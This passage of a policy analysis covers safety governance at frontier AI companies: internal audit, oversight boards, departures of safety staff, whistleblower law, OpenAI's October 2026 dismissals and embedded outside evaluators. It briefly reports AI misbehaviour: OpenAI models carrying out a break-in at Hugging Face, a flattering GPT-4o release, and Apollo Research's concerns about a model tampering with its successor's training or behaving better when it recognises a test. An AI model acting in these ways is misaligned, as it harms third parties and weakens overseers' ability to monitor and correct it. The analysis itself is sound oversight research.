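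OpenAI and Anthropic may soon hire internal auditors anyway, because both plan to sell shares to the public. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as standard at publicly traded companies. However, auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so a new unit could check the spending on a virology test without checking whether the test was valid.

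Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, the systems around it and the company's decisions. The table gives their ratings, with hypothetical examples.

| Subject of the audit | Example | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does a test for dangerous skills measure them properly? | Quickly | High | High |
| Systems | Do the filters cover everyone who has access? | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
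| Decisions | Did the chief executive see the safety staff's objections? | Slowly | Low | Low |

The cheaper audits look like better value for a company with no auditors. Developers already test their models heavily and hire outsiders to test them too, but few people check their systems and decisions. An auditor who knew no biology could have found that the filters did not cover Anthropic's contractors, because this was a failure of systems. An audit of decisions would also show the board how often leaders overrule safety staff, which outsiders cannot currently find out.

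### The costs that advocates admit

Internal audit slows down releases. Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and argues that an auditor would probably still have found flaws, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay might have been in the company's interest because rushed launches can be expensive, but executives facing a rival's launch may disagree.

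Audits also have trouble keeping up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company with an annual audit would release about three models between audits. More frequent audits would be more useful, but they would take more time from safety staff, who are already short of it.

An auditor who can read the code and logs will find more than one who sees only policies, but every additional person with access could leak information. Outside firms are more independent than employees, so a developer may trust them with less. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, so that the company can give different people different levels of access.

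A more basic worry is that internal audit may be only formally independent of management. Schuett acknowledges that executives often find informal ways to influence it. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so a developer might have to choose between an experienced auditor who can't follow the evidence and an AI researcher who used to work for the people under review. Internal audit could also create false confidence if people become less careful because someone else is checking.

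There is little evidence that any of this reduces harm. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model does so. The closest evidence, which concerns only internal audit, comes from a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Researchers compared audited and unaudited units within the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. However, an audit may reassure managers without making anyone safer. The three lines model also did not prevent past scandals, though the companies involved may have applied it badly.

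Even so, the weak evidence is a better reason to start with cheap audits and see what they find than to have no auditors at all. No experiment has shown that companies should audit their accounts either, but investors would be alarmed by a company that didn't.

### The bodies above management

An auditor or a head of safety who reports to the board needs directors willing to act. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an unusual body that is supposed to protect safety from commercial pressure.

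| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | Can delay a release over safety concerns | Elects a majority of the board |
| Who chooses the members | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The existing trustees |
| Publicly known to have overruled management? | No | No |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the first members of its Safety and Security Committee. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The company said the committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved. Kolter confirmed this to the Associated Press in 2025, but would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

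The committee has much more direct power over launches than Anthropic's trust does, but because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether it approves everything. OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee delays each year without revealing anything about the models.

A board can also lose a dispute with its chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. According to Schuett, they reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them, though Schuett cautions that many details are not public. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The dispute was not about a particular launch, so it doesn't show that a board would fail to stop one. But it may make directors hesitate to oppose a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

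Anthropic's trust works more slowly, by electing directors who could replace the chief executive. It has used this power to appoint people such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but is not publicly known to have used it to reverse a management decision. It also has some direct influence over releases through its limited powers over Risk Reports. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic shares directly, so they do not directly lose money if a delay lowers the share price. This makes them more financially independent than almost anyone who works at the company.

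The trustees will soon have to share power with public shareholders and, more importantly, with the founders. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects.

The founders can therefore ignore investors who want faster launches. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their majority. Giving it away would reduce what they gain from a rushed launch, although the remaining 20% may still be worth a great deal.

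But the founders' vote protects Anthropic's caution only while the founders are cautious. Amodei, who shares the final say on releases, is one of them. If the founders wanted to take a risk that the safety staff opposed, the special share would make it harder for other shareholders to object. The founders lose their majority only once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

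The trust is the main body that could still restrain the founders. Its power has no end date, but it can be amended. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards that majority, they would already have most of the votes they needed. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, a discussion of the filing, Frazier (2026) asks Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. A rule that nobody can weaken the trust without the trustees' agreement would help.

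The trustees would also need to hear about a conflict in time to act, but they normally learn of a release decision after it is made. Their power to replace directors is a slow way to stop a launch planned for the following week. It would be much more useful if a safety officer or auditor had the right to contact them before the launch.

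## Why safety leaders leave, and what happens to staff who object

A safety leader who can't persuade executives in time that a launch is a mistake can resign or tell someone outside the company. Many safety leaders have resigned since 2024. Only a few have said that their company ignores its safety staff, though news reports often present each resignation as a sign of this.

### Departures since 2024

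The table covers people who gave up a senior safety post at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, including some who then took another job at the same company. It also includes Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic whose resignation attracted unusual attention. "Stated" reasons come from the person who left, and "reported" reasons come from journalists or the employer.

| Person and post | Left the post | Time in post | Reason | Successor | Next job |
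|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, scalable alignment, Google DeepMind | By February 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | UK AI Security Institute |
| Ilya Sutskever, Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | 10 months | Stated: a personal project | John Schulman | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | 10 months | Stated: disagreed with leaders' priorities | John Schulman | Anthropic |
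| Aleksander Mądry, Preparedness, OpenAI | July 2024 | 9 months | Reported: managers moved him | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Other research at OpenAI |
| John Schulman, alignment, OpenAI | August 2024 | 3 months | Stated: wanted hands-on alignment research | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Unknown | Stated: wanted more freedom to publish | None, team disbanded | Independent policy research |
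| Lilian Weng, safety systems, OpenAI | November 2024 | Over a year | Stated: wanted something new | Johannes Heidecke | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Preparedness, OpenAI | Spring 2025 | About 9 months | Stated: wanted to build things again | Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 | Healthcare work at OpenAI |
| Andrea Vallone, research on users in distress, OpenAI | Late 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
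| Vincent Stark and Norman Mu, safety leads, xAI | Around January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ryan Beiermeister, product policy, OpenAI | January 2026 | Unknown | Disputed dismissal | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | About a year | Stated: a world in danger, and pressure to set values aside | Unknown | Planned to study poetry |
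| Joshua Achiam, mission alignment, OpenAI | Early 2026 | About 16 months | Reported: OpenAI disbanded the team | None | OpenAI's chief futurist until July 2026 |
| Johannes Heidecke, safety systems, OpenAI | July 2026 | 2 years | Reported: left after a reorganisation | Saachi Jain, interim | Unknown |
| Dylan Scandinaro, Preparedness, OpenAI | July 2026 | About 6 months | Reported: "streamlining" | None, Jain took over the work | Research on self-improving AI at OpenAI |
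| Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, OpenAI | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | Unknown | Stated: neither Anthropic nor OpenAI acts responsibly | Unknown | Unknown |
| David Robinson, launch safety reports, OpenAI | October 2026 | 3½ years at the company | Stated: a "broken" culture | Unknown | Unknown |

Nine of these 19 people gave their own reasons for leaving. Leike, Coxon and Robinson openly criticised how their employer handled safety, and Sharma hinted at a similar complaint. Schulman explicitly said the opposite, writing that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to investing in alignment research. He then joined Anthropic and left after about six months.

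Several people gave up their posts without public argument. Candela had quietly stopped leading the Preparedness team weeks before he announced on LinkedIn that he was now "an intern", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems from Weng three years later, Stan reports. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Achiam's seven staff moved to other teams when OpenAI disbanded his. In August, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reported the exit of Bakalar, who had earlier been chief ethicist at Meta.

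Most of the cases in the table involve OpenAI, but this is poor evidence that it treats safety staff worse than its rivals do. Journalists follow OpenAI more closely, and its former staff often explain publicly why they left. People who leave Google DeepMind may simply say less in public. In 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had kept some departing British staff on paid leave for up to a year to stop them from joining a competitor. Staff in that position have good reason not to criticise the company while it is still paying them.

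People also move between developers. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all left OpenAI for Anthropic, although Scandinaro moved the other way. In July 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) noted that several former OpenAI staff had already joined Anthropic. This concentrates experienced staff at Anthropic and weakens OpenAI's safety teams, so a resignation that looks like a gain for caution at Anthropic may leave OpenAI with fewer people able to find faults in its next model.

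### What the critics said

Leike resigned in May 2024 after what he described as a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and research on controlling future models. He also complained that his team lacked computing power. This is more useful than a general complaint about culture because it can be checked against OpenAI's promise to give the team a specific share of its computing power.

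Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within days. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes their statement that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They defended the company's record and said its safety work would have to keep improving with each model. They didn't say how much computing power the team had received, which would have settled one of Leike's complaints.

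Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a much broader warning, that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face contributed to the decision, and that lawmakers and others outside the industry took notice. OpenAI's models carried out the break-in, so it makes more sense as a reason to leave Anthropic if Coxon thought the race between the developers was the main problem.

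Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded with a personal estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade is more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. Both can be true, since a developer can sell fairly safe models while helping to bring about much more dangerous ones. Hubinger therefore concedes much of Coxon's case and mainly disputes how close the danger is.

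Robinson's criticism is the most relevant to company standards because he wrote some of them. 刘 reports that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he now thinks a missing rule is not the problem. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that AI needs the rigour of a nuclear plant. He also called the culture broken in an NPR interview with Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

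The essay mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. As a hypothetical illustration, if each launch had a 10% chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 12 launches would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

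Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it could not undo the break-in at Hugging Face in the same way. A company that learns only from its failures will eventually have one that does too much harm to accept, so Robinson's argument gets stronger as models become more capable.

OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had delayed models and abandoned a training run in the weeks before he left, but those steps mostly followed incidents, which was the pattern he criticized. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how frontier models fail. A developer could therefore adopt a nuclear operator's attitude to risk without being able to calculate risk the same way.

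### What turnover proves

People leave jobs for ordinary reasons, so a list of departures means little without some idea of how many to expect. Suppose a developer has ten safety leaders, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any given year because of a better offer, illness or boredom. The chance that a particular leader is still there after two years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so on average 3.6 of the original ten will have left without any conflict. Five such developers would lose an average of 18 leaders in two years, enough for a news story about every six weeks.

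Luck could easily make one company look much worse than the others. On the same assumptions, a developer has about an 11% chance of losing six or more of its ten leaders in two years. With five developers, there is about a 43% chance that at least one loses that many, and that company would get most of the press coverage.

Reported departure dates can also mislead. In May 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus listed Sutskever, Leike and two researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, as having left OpenAI within "the last week or so", in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. Kokotajlo had actually left in April and Saunders in February. Because the news came out together, departures spread over three months looked like a single walkout.

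Some of OpenAI's turnover is harder to explain by chance. Three consecutive heads of Preparedness each left the post in less than a year. If each had a 20% chance of leaving that quickly, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. However, the reasons in the table suggest they left more because the company kept rearranging the team than because they were resigning in protest.

The fall in OpenAI's AGI safety staff from about 30 to about 16 in 2024 is also too large for normal turnover. At 20% annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose six people in an average year, and would lose 14 or more only about once in a thousand years. But this assumes that people decide to leave independently, and colleagues often follow a manager they admire. The staff numbers are also an estimate from Kokotajlo, who had called the race to build AGI "reckless" and thought the profit motive was leading OpenAI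 to take dangerous steps. OpenAI told Fortune that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

Other evidence would do more than a head count to show a conflict over safety:

- Safety staff leave much faster than other researchers at the same company with similar pay and similar offers from rivals.
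- Departures follow soon after leaders overrule a particular objection.
- People from different teams describe the same decision without having agreed on a story.
- The person makes a claim that someone with access to the company's records could check, as Leike did about computing power.
- The person gives up something valuable in order to speak.

Staff outside the safety teams have also complained. When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, he told colleagues of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and serving as "an informal promotional entity" for the company, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). He studied the economy rather than catastrophic risk, so his complaint suggests that commercial pressure affected more than one kind of inconvenient research.

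Money makes the motives of former staff harder to judge. 刘 describes online commenters who suspect that people discover their principles once they are rich, and who want everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The commenters may be partly right, but a rich critic can still be right about a training run. If only rich employees can afford to resign, then others who share their concerns are keeping quiet, which is more worrying.

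At almost no cost, a developer could publish yearly turnover for its safety staff and its other researchers, along with the number who mentioned safety in their exit interviews. These figures would settle much of the question of why safety staff leave.

### How staff can object

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself, Vox reported in May 2024. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused even though he estimated that his shares were worth about 85% of his family's wealth, and his willingness to lose them makes his criticism more believable.

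Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. No one can know how many people with something to say had already signed, so outsiders can infer very little from the absence of criticism by staff who left before the change.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI developers to stop enforcing agreements that bar staff from criticizing the company over risks, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked developers to protect people who went public after other routes had failed. In response, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline, and it later published its policy on raising concerns.

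Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 it admitted that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them. It then promised in version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

That policy also required Anthropic to protect staff who reported breaches of it from retaliation, investigate their reports, and correct any breaches it confirmed. But these requirements applied only to breaches of the policy. After Anthropic removed most of its duties to stop, an employee who thought a launch was reckless might have no breach to report.

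California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff from retaliation. It covers frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or is breaking the act, they may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The developer may not punish them for doing so.

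The act also makes large developers provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If a case reaches court and the employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, which is hard to prove if it put nothing in writing.

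But the protection has large gaps. It doesn't cover a salesperson who discovers a dangerous practice, since assessing risk is not part of the job. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or researchers at a rival developer. An employee must also guess what a court would count as a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Much of what safety staff worry about, such as a test cut from three weeks to one, is hard to connect to a disaster on that scale.

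Federal law provides less AI-specific protection. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect staff nationwide who report AI security flaws or violations of federal law. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, their staff will also gain securities-law protection for reporting fraud against shareholders. That could help someone who knows the company has told investors something false about safety, but it wouldn't help someone whose employer has taken a dangerous risk and described it accurately.

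### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing development until safety can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling for it.

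The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the same day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had acted "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

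| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Balesni | They violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once |
| What did Korbak do wrong? | Managers objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and nothing in writing | No public details, but the misconduct of the three went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
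| What did Balesni do wrong? | Nothing. He took part in cross-company talks that board members and executives knew about, and removed sensitive details first | No public details |
| What did Wang do wrong? | She accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive and told the executive within minutes | No public details |
| Did they leak to the press? | No, neither news of Astra's design nor news of their own dismissal | Had not said publicly, by 9 October, which information they mishandled |
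| Will OpenAI keep working with outside evaluators? | It may use the dismissals as an excuse to cut back | It remains committed to them |
| Can staff still speak up? | Their former colleagues are afraid to | "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" |

The dispute over Wang's email shows how little outsiders can check. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox so she could help with recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't, and the executive's messages then appeared among her own. OpenAI must have records of her request and of every message she opened, so it could easily show whether this is true. It may have good reasons not to publish them, such as employment law or her privacy, but she has raised the subject herself.

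OpenAI called its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues write that for the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak followed them as they stood. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different rules. A general ban on sharing secrets might have been clear even if nobody had decided which facts about the break-in METR could hear in an informal call. If the alleged violations involved those undecided details, OpenAI punished people for guessing wrong about rules it had not yet set.

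The letter also denies that the three gave The Information its September story about a technique behind Astra. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the story concerned OpenAI's ability to monitor the model. The three say the story damaged their efforts to get developers to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor. That is a plausible reason not to leak, though it doesn't rule out a careless remark. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never asked them about one.

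The company's explanation did not satisfy Achiam, who had left in July. He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he said that the type of information mattered a great deal and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to justify such a drastic and potentially harmful step. This seems right. Even though a company can't let staff hand its designs to rivals, it can't expect people to trust an accusation that it won't describe.

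OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that he had earlier warned the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of the warning. Two similar disputes in three years suggest that OpenAI's rules on talking to outsiders have long been hard to follow, though they don't prove a pattern of retaliation.

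Whatever the truth about the three, their former colleagues must now decide how much to tell an evaluator. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Suppose a researcher would lose $5 million in unvested shares if OpenAI dismissed her, and she thinks an informal call to METR carries a 1% risk of dismissal. The call has an expected cost of $50,000, so she will probably send a formal email instead. An evaluator who learns only what staff are willing to put in formal emails will miss a good deal.

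The letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, avoid developing models whose reasoning is harder to monitor while it depends on that monitoring for safety, and say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. NPR reports that OpenAI told staff in an internal memo that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Publishing the rules on contact with outsiders would be the easiest way for OpenAI to show that it means this.

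SB 53 may not help the three much. They probably fall within the group it protects, because they assessed AI risk for a living. But the act covers disclosures to the government or to a manager, not conversations with METR or with safety researchers at another developer. To use it, they would need to show that OpenAI was really punishing them for something they had told their superiors or the authorities.

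On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on new models in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The request had no legal force, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following month.

### Staying or leaving

On 8 October, the day the three researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Part of the case for leaving is that frontier developers need skilled people and a reputation for caution, both of which are scarce and which safety researchers supply. A researcher who stays may improve a few tests while making it easier for the company to hire, raise money and reassure governments. Leaving also allows them to work for an evaluator or a regulator,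 and to speak without asking a press office.

Staff who stay can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion. Hubinger works at Anthropic while putting the risk of extinction above 10%, which makes sense only if working on the problem from inside reduces the risk. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for a slowdown. People who lost or gave up their jobs have not always told others to leave. Korbak and colleagues urged those who remain at OpenAI to keep holding it to its mission. In his parting message in 2024, Leike told his former colleagues that they could "ship" the necessary culture change and that he was counting on them (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

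How much good a person does by staying depends on who would take the job otherwise. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance each year of catching a serious flaw that everyone else would miss, and a typical replacement has a 4% chance. By staying, she raises the yearly chance of catching such a flaw by only one percentage point, so she might well do more good elsewhere.

But if Bengio persuaded most careful researchers to leave at once, the company would have to hire people with less skill or less concern. If the typical replacement then had a 1% chance of catching the flaw, each departure would lower the chance of catching it by four percentage points instead of one. His advice therefore does the least harm when few people follow it, unless enough people leave together to slow the company down, which might happen if capability researchers joined them. A developer that lost only its safety staff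 could still train models, and its framework would not necessarily stop it from releasing them with fewer people to test them.

A threat to leave can achieve more than leaving. OpenAI's August pause may be an example, if Freedman was right that more researchers would otherwise have left. Only people who stay can make that threat again. But leaders will stop believing it if nobody ever leaves, so those who stay get some of their influence from those who left.

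The threat to quit will also weaken if AI makes researchers easier to replace. Staff who stay to use their influence later should decide in advance what would make them use it, and tell someone who will hold them to that decision.

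## Outside checks on internal teams

Safety staff who lose an argument inside a developer have more influence if someone outside can find out about it. Regulators in California and Europe can now demand some of the evidence, and regulators in New York will be able to do so in January 2027. Independent researchers have begun to work inside OpenAI, while other organisations review or rate what developers publish.

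### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies in full to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework that covers ten subjects. The subjects include how the company reviews the evidence on risk before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and which "internal governance practices" ensure that staff carry out the framework.

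The act does not prescribe those practices. A company whose safety staff can only advise complies by saying so and acting accordingly.

With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would count as a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and it happened during a hacking test.

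California law prohibits an AI company from breaking its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about following it. The law exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations.

The European Union's rules go further into a company's organisation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies publish summaries only where that helps assess or reduce risk, so the regulator sees much more than the public does.

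Commitment 8 of the Code requires each signatory to assign people to oversee risk management, own the risks, support and monitor that work, and assure the board or a similar body that it is adequate. A signatory is presumed to have done this properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk management and the executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run research or product development.

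OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, could not be that executive. The company may have given the job to someone else, or it may meet the commitment another way, since the presumption describes only one acceptable arrangement. But a European official could reasonably ask who does the job.

The commitment also requires signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If it had applied to OpenAI in 2024, a regulator could have examined Jan Leike's complaint on social media that his team lacked computing power.

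The Commission can punish a developer for breaching the AI Act, but not merely for breaking the Code or a framework written under it. Still, a developer that ignored its own framework would struggle to show that it had met the act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, test a model itself or order a company to withdraw one.

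New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law, including its requirement that developers obey their own frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. The ban would have let the state enforce a standard that the companies had not written.

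| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The framework and a report with each model | Summaries, where needed | The framework and a report with each model |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
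| Is breaking one's own framework an offence? | Yes | Not in itself | Yes |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine equals about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its rate in the three months to June. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $27 billion, and the maximum European fine would be roughly $800 million. Only a fine of that size could rival what a company loses by delaying a major model. The American laws rely more on embarrassment, the chance of several violations at once, and the discomfort of explaining a lawsuit to investors.

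An early test of the California act came from a campaign group rather than the state. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High hacking capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore required safeguards against misconduct by the model itself. OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

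To win in court, the attorney general would have to show that the group read the rule correctly, and the company's staff are the best witnesses to what it meant.

OpenAI has further duties that its rivals do not, under an agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 in return for permission to restructure. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, grades the company on its first year under the agreement. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, had to appoint one more director who does not sit on the company's board. It chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

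That makes two such directors out of 11. According to the site, OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because the other nine have duties to both the mission and the investors. The site also suggests that the appointment may have been mainly for good publicity, which is harder to support, since Christiano can object to a launch regardless of why he was invited. Still, two directors can't outvote nine, and outsiders don't see what the directors considered when they approved a model.

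### Why evaluators want to work inside

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside teams examined the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack. These teams used their own methods, which makes their findings more informative than a repeat of the company's tests.

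But a team that tests a model shortly before release misses much of what matters. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive AI, gives three reasons. First, a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before customers receive it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

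Apollo concludes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors also supports this argument, since an evaluator could have tested the model for months without learning that the filters were off for 50,000 people.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, with embedded assessors as a first step. Anthropic pledged to give such assessors employee-level access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one of these principles, the company should have time to fix findings before anyone publishes them.

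Delaying publication is normal for a security flaw, because publishing early would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a safety test is too weak, because nobody can exploit that finding and a launch may go ahead before the public sees it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposed that developers make specific safety claims for assessors to try to prove or disprove. A claim such as "our monitors cover all internal use" is easy to check and embarrassing to get wrong, whereas an assessor invited only to look around may find nothing because there is no specific claim to test.

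### The four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presents them as part of its commitments under an accord with the White House. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this link plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention a stronger promise Altman had made.

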